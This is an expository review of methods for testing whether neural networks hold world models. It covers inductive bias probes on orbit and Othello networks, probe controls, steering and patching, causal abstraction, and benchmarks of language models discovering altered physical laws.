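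Both findings fit the suggestion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the network generalises from overall resemblance between boards. Two boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than other pairs do, so such a network would group them too. A board with one wrong disc also often allows the same moves as the correct board. Scores for networks without pre-training would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only pre-trained networks.

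### Why an untrained transformer scores so well

The transformer that was not pre-trained on Othello games matched the pre-trained one on R-IB and beat it on D-IB, though it cannot have learned anything about the board from 100 examples with random answers. Yet on Majority Tiles, where the answer depends on the board, pre-training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The pre-trained network therefore contained something useful for new tasks about the board that the probe did not detect.

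The choice of inputs may explain part of this. To stop a network from doing well just by noticing which moves a sequence contained, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that consist of the same ten moves in different orders. But the inputs also include the shorter sequences at the start of each opening, which do not all contain the same moves. Sequences with different sets of moves always lead to different boards because they fill different squares, so a network that ignored the order of moves could still tell these boards apart.

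The random answers are another problem. D-IB counts any two different boards as equally different, even if they differ by only one disc. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to give such similar boards the same answer, as a person might, and would score lower for it. Majority Tiles suits such a network better, since changing one disc rarely changes the majority.

Vafa and colleagues defend the probe by reporting that networks with better scores also transfer better to the natural tasks, but their published scores show the opposite. They combine the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and list the correlation of this ratio with accuracy on each task as 0.48 for Majority Tiles, 0.65 for the balance of discs between the two halves of the board, and 0.96 for the balance along its edges. These figures are given without signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives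 the same sizes, but all three correlations are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to do worse on the new tasks.

The RNN without pre-training causes much of this. Its answers are close to random, which gives it a very high D-IB and a ratio of about 23, while no other network has a ratio above 5. With that RNN excluded, the correlation for the edge task is still about −0.4. The published results therefore don't support using this ratio to predict which network will transfer well.

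The scores also depend heavily on how many examples the tester supplies. Going from 10 to 500 examples lowered the pre-trained transformer's R-IB score from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB score from 0.363 to 0.853. A single pair of scores is hard to interpret without a comparison network fine-tuned on the same data.

### Representations that fine-tuning does not reach

A network can contain a good representation of a domain and still fail to use it for something new. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared in the data only as code numbers. The seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three. The network that learned all seven never saw a coordinate, but its activations contained a recognisable map of the world.

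Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After learning angles that involved Atlantis, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after learning distances it could answer only questions about distance. Training on distances together with another task tended to give worse results than training on the other task alone.

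A probe trained on the real cities showed where the network had placed Atlantis. The errors in the estimated coordinates were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distances as when it did not. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself did not cause the errors. Park concludes that training on distances made the network store the new cities outside its existing map. The networks were small, and Park describes the evidence as correlational.

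Something similar could have happened in the orbit experiment. The model might already have had a good way to calculate forces, and fine-tuning might have taught it a separate, worse one. Testing this requires checking whether the network represents forces before any fine-tuning.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found an earlier problem, in how it represented position. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which tokens are close together in space. The best linear fit from the learned numbers to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from that fit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Since the force depends on distance, a network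 with such a poor spatial map could hardly calculate it.

Liu and colleagues studied the cause with a simpler object that swings back and forth along a line. For a vocabulary of *V* position tokens and *D* tokens of training data, the error of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of positions therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making each token's list of numbers longer stopped helping at about eight numbers.

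One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the poor results with numbers to small errors, which accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions and can send a planet into the sun or out of the system. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

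Even then, the network did not clearly represent forces. Liu and colleagues next changed the context window, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's mechanics, two positions a short time Δ*t* apart are enough to predict the next:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Linear probes gave these R² values for networks with short and long windows:

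| Quantity read from the activations | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network trained with the short window represents forces almost exactly, while the one trained with the long window represents ellipses. Intermediate windows gave intermediate results. The ellipse network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out small errors.

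These results show that the orbit network's failure depended partly on how the researchers presented the data, not only on what a transformer can learn. They do not show that the improved networks would pass the original test, because Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not repeat the earlier study's fine-tuning. Their paper describes that study as finding no gravitational force in the network's internal representations, but the study measured how the network generalised after fine-tuning.

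Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet, one time interval and a sun of the same mass every time. The fixed mass matters because two positions reveal a planet's location and velocity, but not how strongly its sun attracts it. In the original data, the suns' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, so a window of two positions would not have been enough. The short-window network has learned how one particular sun pulls on a planet, which is less general than Newton's law.

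### What the tester postulates

Both networks predict orbits well. A planet's state can be described by its position and velocity, or by the ellipse it follows and its place on that ellipse. If the sun's pull is known, each description determines the other, so two histories that end in the same state under one also end in the same state under the other. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish a network that uses Newton's description from one that uses Kepler's.

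The result of the more general version of the probe depends on which new tasks the tester decides should be easy to learn. Vafa and colleagues chose simple functions of masses, positions and velocities. A tester who chose simple functions of the ellipse's length and width would be testing for Kepler's description, and might pass a network that had failed before. The Othello result also depends on the tester's choice. A network that groups boards by their legal moves fails if the states are defined as boards, but would do well if they were defined as sets of legal moves.

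A low score is therefore evidence against one proposed world model, but it doesn't show what the network generalises from instead. The choice of world model still isn't arbitrary, because Newton's description remains correct after changes that make Kepler's wrong. Such changes can distinguish two networks that predict undisturbed orbits equally well. If a collision knocks a planet off course, the short-window network needs only two positions after the collision to predict the new path, while the long-window network would still be using dozens of positions from the planet's old ellipse.

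A harder test is to halve the sun's mass while a planet is in a circular orbit. By Newton's law of gravity, the planet is then moving exactly fast enough to escape, and it never returns. Both of Liu and colleagues' networks would presumably keep it in orbit, since neither has had to represent the sun's mass as a variable.

### Tests on general-purpose language models

Each network so far learned a single small domain. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force experiment on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. This method can show how a model extends the examples in one prompt, but not what it would generalise from after further training. They did not run the full probe, so these models have no R-IB or D-IB scores.

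More recent studies let language models experiment in worlds with unfamiliar physics. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model chooses where to place test particles, sees how they move, then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. It passes only if its predictions are accurate and another language model judges its explanation at least 90% correct against an expert's description of that world.

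Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions overall but passed only 36% within five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, although the two models' average explanation scores were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59). The best models did worst on worlds with a hidden feature, such as an extra dimension.

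The prompt in that study warns the model that the laws may be unfamiliar. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave no such warning. They let 12 current models explore a simulated room for up to 100 turns, and altered one physical law in 14 of the 15 versions of the room. In one version, two balls exchanged colours whenever they collided. A collision between a red ball and a blue ball looks the same whether they exchange colours or each flips to the other colour, so GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

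Yang and colleagues also handle rival descriptions differently from the inductive bias probe. Their judge accepts a mechanism that differs from the one built into the room if it predicts the same observations under every intervention the room allows. Even so, only GPT-6 Astra discovered any of the laws with adequate evidence, in 16.7% of its runs. The share rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue for each room. Its experiments nearly always supported its claims, but the claims often covered only part of the law. In one room it established that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

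## Finding a representation of the world inside a network and testing whether it is used

Two networks can both predict orbits well while one represents forces and the other ellipses. Their predictions for undisturbed planets do not reveal which is which, but their activations do. The usual search for a representation inside a network has five steps:

1. Choose a fact about the world, such as what a square on a board contains.
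2. Train a probe to read that fact from the network's activations.
3. Compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on controls, where it has no such representation to find.
4. Change the activations so that they represent a different fact.
5. Check whether the output changes as the new fact requires.

The first three steps can establish that the information is present. Only the last two test whether the network uses it.

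### Reading a fact from the activations

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. It can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute the answer rather than read it from the activations, for example by calculating an Othello board from a stored list of moves.

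Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to tell from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

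| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, and it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Which layer scores higher can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

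*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task would only memorise. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising, but it doesn't rule out that the probe calculates. For Othello, where the worry is that the probe calculates, a more relevant control is a network of the same design with random weights. That network still passes on some information about the moves, but it has learned nothing about the game.

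Linear probes can work well even on random networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world described by two numbers and passed it through networks with random weights. Once a network had about 100 units per layer, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They suggest also testing the reverse, by predicting the activations from the facts. In networks with 1,024 units, the two numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in a random network's activations, and for 99% in a network trained to output them with a penalty on large weights. A language model represents thousands of things at once, so no single fact could account for most of the variation in its activations. Still, the result is a good reason never to report a probe's accuracy without a random network for comparison.

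The input may also already contain the fact. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) re-examines the finding that language models represent where places are and when historical figures died. It uses static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Probes on these embeddings could also predict places' coordinates and people's years of death. Language models did better on several tasks, but where the advantage could be examined, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predictions of the order within a country or century, which a real map or timeline would supply, improved much less.

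*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why a network that learns only how often place names occur together ends up with something like a map. That frequency depends mainly on the distance between the places. The paper still treats the map as important, because the network can use it in later computation. Whether the network had to work out a fact and whether it uses the fact are separate questions. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of geometric constraints in technical drawings, checks the first by probing the raw input, in addition to the more usual controls of random weights and shuffled labels.

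### Changing the represented fact

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that process the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. A tester who edited only the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have missed the activations that affected the answer.

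The simplest way to test whether a network uses information is to remove it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the direction in the activations that carries a feature, deleted that direction and measured how much worse the model performed. A drop in performance shows that something along that direction mattered. It is weaker evidence that the network used the direction as a record of the particular fact, because deleting it may have damaged something else.

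Replacing the fact with another is a stricter test, since the tester can predict exactly how the output should change. One way to do this, called steering, is to add the probe's direction for the new fact to the activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of test on the broader category a word belongs to. Probes could read the category in all four language models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

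Patching is the other way to test whether a model uses a representation, and it needs no probe. Suppose one story puts a glass at the edge of a table and another puts it in the middle, and in both a cat then jumps onto the table. The tester runs the model on both stories, copies the activations at the word "edge" from one layer of the first run into the matching position in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the model now predicts a broken glass, the copied activations carried the information that changed the prediction. The tester can repeat this for each layer and word to trace where the information goes. A good control is a pair of stories that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the glass.

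Patching may put a network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this must eventually happen in a simple case. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1, so that (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both possible. Replacing the first number of the second pair with the first number of the first pair gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre. The network's response to this pair may reveal little about how it normally works.

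*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews other ways patching can mislead. Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, although Wu and colleagues dispute how often this happens. Later parts of a network can also compensate for a change, which hides the effect of information the network uses. And a tester who allows a sufficiently complicated translation between activations and facts can match any network to any algorithm. Powerful probes have the same problem, and editing the activations does not solve it.

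### The board inside the Othello network

The best-known search for a world model in a network's activations is the work on Othello from 2022 and 2023. The networks are tiny by current standards and matter now mainly as the origin of the method, but they are still the clearest example of all five steps.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to say whether it was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer, for the network trained on random games and for one with random weights:

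| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was accurate only on the trained network, so it was not simply calculating the board from whatever it received. This control is not conclusive, because the trained network might store the moves in a form that makes the calculation easier. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* recounts that Melanie Mitchell was unimpressed for this reason. She changed her mind only when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work too, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. This change raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6%.

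The change matters because a linear probe can't combine ownership with whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe that receives *m* and *t* can only compute a score of the form

*am* + *bt* + *c*

The score should be positive for black discs, where (*m*, *t*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative for white discs, where it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two scores for each colour add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

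If the network records *m*, a linear probe for colour can therefore identify empty squares but does no better than chance on the colour of each disc. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so the probe's expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, which is what Nanda and colleagues found. The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had tested for colour instead of *m*. The network had still recorded the board, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent.

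One of their controls is hard to interpret. Linear probes on a network with random weights scored about 35%, although a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. The main result doesn't depend on this control, because another baseline, guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game, scores only 61.8%.

To edit the board, Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activations in whatever direction made the nonlinear probe more confident of the new colour:

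*x* ← *x* − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to *x*)

Here *x* stands for the activations at the latest move, and α sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose a row contains one of the player's discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square. The player can legally move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If the edit changes that disc to the player's colour, the move no longer traps anything in that row and should disappear from the network's predictions, unless it traps a disc in another direction.

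Editing a single layer was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from unedited information. Editing five layers in succession worked best. For each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which makes 0.12 equivalent to about one illegal move in 17 positions.

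On another 1,000 edited boards, which no legal game could produce, the average was only 0.06. No game in the training data contained these boards, so the network cannot have memorised which moves go with them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the board, with an average of 0.02 errors. An edit this simple is less likely to build in the desired answer.

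The edits don't show that every prediction depends on the recorded board. In the second half of the game, the network often had the right list of legal moves before the layer where the complete board first appeared. Nanda and colleagues suspect that as the board fills up, the network uses both simpler rules and the recorded board. Edits to late positions still worked (0.112 errors), which suggests that it hasn't stopped using the board.

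### Larger models trained on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than models trained only on Othello, and often did worse. With 2,000 random games, for example, GPT-2 made illegal moves 74.4% of the time if it had been trained on text first and 49.2% if it had not.

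Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because a probe can rely on accidental correlations. They instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's for the same game. The matched activations were up to 99% similar on their measure, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

The similarity shows that different models process the games in a similar way. But all the models received the same moves, so they could resemble each other just because they store the moves in similar ways, without representing a board. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations in these comparisons, so the earlier experiments are still better evidence that such networks use a board.

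### Where objects are in a sentence

Ordinary language is harder to test because nobody can list every state of the world it describes. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested only spatial relations. They gave Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence by itself because the input names the relation.

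The geometry of the probes is more informative. In a spatial model, "below" should be the opposite direction to "above", and "above and left" should be the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues compared such sums with the actual diagonal relations. When they reduced the activations to their few main dimensions, the average similarity was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In the full activations, which the network computes with, it was only 0.40.

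They then added the direction for a relation to the activations just before the model answered, and asked it where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials, but success varied widely:

| Above | Below | Left | Right | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 62% | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That explanation does not obviously account for why "behind", a single word, was the hardest to steer.

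Even the perfect scores may have occurred because the edit moved the cup in the model's representation of the scene, or only because it made the word "above" more likely as the next word. The test could not distinguish these explanations, because the correct answer was the name of the direction added. A better question would have an answer that depends on the cup's position without naming it, such as which object gets wet if the cup leaks. The study also covers only fixed arrangements, so it does not test whether the model represents what happens when something moves.

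### Possible and impossible events

A causal model of the physical world should rule some events out. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues tested whether language models' activations distinguish four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is commonplace, with snow is unlikely, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is nonsensical. The study covered 11 models with up to 13 billion weights, from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

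For each two categories, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in the critical words, recorded the activations at the final full stop and averaged the differences:

*v* = average of (*r*₊ − *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair. The method classifies a new pair by checking which sentence's activations point further in the direction *v*. It only takes an average, so it has little capacity to solve the problem by itself.

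They found the directions with one set of sentences, which had impossible events such as baking a cake in a freezer, and tested them on three others, which included different kinds of violation, such as being born with two wings. In the models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports roughly 85% accuracy even for similar categories such as unlikely and impossible.

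Lepori and colleagues also predicted how people would classify each event. They fitted a simple statistical model to three of the directions and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. These are examples they give for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights:

| "Someone is about to..." | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
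| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison gives the activations a slight advantage because they provide three numbers per sentence, while sentence probability provides only one. But sets of three random directions, and the three directions in which the activations vary most, also predicted people's answers less well than the original three.

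### Causal constraints or degrees of plausibility

Lepori, quoted by Brown University, said the results suggest that the models capture "something like the causal constraints of the real world". A more modest explanation is that the activations reflect how well the parts of an event usually go together. Ice fits well with chilling a drink, snow fits less well, fire fits badly, and "yesterday" doesn't fit at all because it isn't a physical thing.

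Some findings are evidence against a single scale of plausibility. The direction that separates commonplace from unlikely events matched people's ratings of how likely an event is, while the one that separates impossible from nonsensical events mainly matched how easy a sentence is to imagine. For the data with all four categories, leaving out any of the three directions made predictions of people's answers worse. The direction that separates unlikely from impossible events is the most relevant to causal constraints, but its meaning is the least clear because it correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, making sense and even grammar.

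Several scales of plausibility would still not amount to a causal model, because the categories mark whether an event can happen, not what prevents it. A story that changes the cause would be a better test. If an electrician in the story rebuilds a freezer so that it heats to 200 degrees, it can bake a cake but can no longer make ice. A model that represents why freezers freeze things should reverse its judgements about both, whereas one that has only learned to associate freezers with ice should keep its old ones. Lepori and colleagues propose a different extension, testing sentences that break different physical laws. This would show which constraints the models' judgements reflect, but not whether those constraints follow from a common cause.

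The evidence that the models use these directions is also preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models while the models completed 30 sentences. When they pushed the activations towards "impossible", Gemma's completions for how to feed a child changed from a spoon or a bottle of milk to a song, a video game or a snake. But the same change also produced a laser as a way to measure furniture, which is possible, and turned Llama's completions for how to treat a wound into fragments such as "Japanese" and "3".

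Their numerical measure was the improbability of the new text under the unedited model. This rose in the expected order, from unlikely to impossible to nonsensical. However, any sufficiently disruptive edit could make text less probable, and the test did not include edits in random directions of the same size.

### A cause of the output and a representation of causes

When an edit succeeds and the controls rule out other explanations, the representation is a cause of the output. But it need not represent causes in the world, as with the sentiment neuron described earlier. The Othello board edits show that the record of the discs affects the predicted moves, but a record of where the discs are doesn't include what a move would do to them.

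Nanda and colleagues studied the effects of moves more directly, using a probe to detect which discs the latest move had turned over. When they removed this information for one disc, the network's predictions largely matched those expected if the disc had not turned, with an average of 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. The network therefore uses a record of what a move has changed. It could compute this record from a general rule about trapping discs or from many separate rules for particular squares.

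The umbrella example from earlier shows why editing a fact is not enough to test for causal knowledge. Suppose an edit makes a language model represent a passer-by as carrying an umbrella. The edit is an intervention on the network, but it affects the rest of the network in the same way as observing an umbrella would. The model should therefore put the chance of rain at 0.79, whether it represents rain as causing umbrellas or umbrellas as causing rain.

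To separate the two models, the tester has to describe an intervention in the story itself. In one version the passer-by brought the umbrella from home, and in the other a shop was handing umbrellas to everyone. The correct chances of rain are 0.79 and 0.3, while the rival model gives 0.79 for both. If a language model gets both right, patching can test how it does so. Copying the activations that represent the umbrella's source from the shop story into the home story should lower the language model's estimate to 0.3, while it still represents the passer-by as carrying an umbrella.

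## Telling one unified model from many separate shortcuts

When researchers edit the Othello network's record of a disc, its predicted moves change to match. This shows the network uses the record, but not how it gets from the record to a legal move. It might apply one rule about trapping discs to the whole board, or a separate rule to each of hundreds of local arrangements. To find out, a tester needs a hypothesis about the steps of the computation and a way to check each one.

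### Causal abstraction

The usual method is causal abstraction. The tester writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, called the algorithm, whose variables are the intermediate results. A network implements the algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two:

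*S* = *a* + *b*

output = *S* + *c*

The tester runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, where *S* is 3, and on 4 + 5 + 6, where *S* is 9. The tester then repeats the first run, but replaces the part of the network's internal state that supposedly carries *S* with the same part from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

A single success with these numbers proves little. Each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so a part that carried the sum of any two of them would also produce 12. If the second run is 4 + 7 + 9, the predictions differ:

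| What the inserted part carries | Output |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Sum of the first and third | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| Sum of the last two | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| Sum of all three | 20 |

In practice the tester uses many pairs of runs and reports how often the output matches the algorithm's, a score known as interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation:

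τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to those variables.

The translation is necessary because networks rarely store a variable in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds *S* + 2*c*, another holds 2*S* − *c*, and later layers compute the answer from both. The neurons hold 9 and 3 in the run on 1 + 2 + 3, and 29 and 13 in the run on 4 + 7 + 9. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives an answer of 18, and copying only the second neuron's value gives 8. But the tester can recover *S* as (first + 2 × second) / 5 and *c* as (2 × first − second) / 5. To change *S* to 11 and keep *c* at 3, the tester sets the neurons to 17 and 19, and the network then answers 14, as the hypothesis predicts.

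Testers usually don't know the right translation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns one by adjusting it until the inserted values produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs have the same relation ("same" or "different"). The natural algorithm computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons directly, but they could after a rotation, which is a linear translation like the one in the example.

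### When any network fits any algorithm

A translation found by training might do some of the computing itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task the network performs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that every layer gives each input its own activations. It also assumes that every output can be produced by setting the activations of any one layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

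A network that has memorised the answer to every sum of three numbers shows roughly why the theorem holds. It never computes *S*, the sum of the first two numbers. But its activations differ for every input, so a complex enough translation can identify the input from them and label the run on 1 + 2 + 3 as "*S* = 3, *c* = 3". When the tester changes *S* to 11, the translation can convert "*S* = 11, *c* = 3" back into any activations that lead the network to answer 14. The test succeeds every time because the translation does the addition.

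Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if "running a program" is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program.

Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training finds such translations in practice. They first tested a small network that solved the task with two pairs of objects almost perfectly. With linear translations, the algorithm that judges each pair fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With non-linear translations, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex translations reached over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

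Their other main task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person who acts later in the sentence was named first or second. The networks were Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. The two smallest never learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex translation matched that model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The fit was also perfect for untrained versions of the smallest models. A linear translation came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model.

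The complex translations fit poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names. This shortcut is in the tester's instrument, so it is not evidence about the language model.

Geiger and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the translations were hard to learn. But they were hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms tested on the pairs of objects, a strange one in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. The other two algorithms were easy to fit.

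### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to allow only linear translations. This assumes that networks store variables linearly, so the test will miss any that they don't. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol as a direction in the activations and its position as the size of the activations along that direction. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large language model. Linear translations can also perform part of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that the fit sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy on the task.

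Researchers can also report how well translations of increasing complexity fit both the trained network and one with random weights. A hypothesis is better supported if a simple translation fits the trained network but not the random one. This assumes that simpler translations are closer to how the network works. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition about their Pythia results but write that they cannot justify it formally.

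A tester can also check the translation on unseen inputs, for example by training it on sums of numbers below 50 and testing it on larger ones. Geiger and colleagues favour this approach because they think an explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. They allow any translation when saying that a network implements an algorithm, but they do not think every such statement explains much. The tester has to know which new inputs the algorithm should cover. The test is also not enough by itself, because a powerful translation could learn to add and then pass on numbers it had never seen. The evidence is therefore much more convincing when a tester combines simple translations, unseen inputs and a comparison with a random network than when they use only one of these.

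### Local rules for Othello

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the rules inside the Othello network. They found a neuron in an early layer that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", and does nothing similar elsewhere on the board. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record.

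Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Some respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edge moves are rarely legal early on. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably combines many independent rules, but they called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm.

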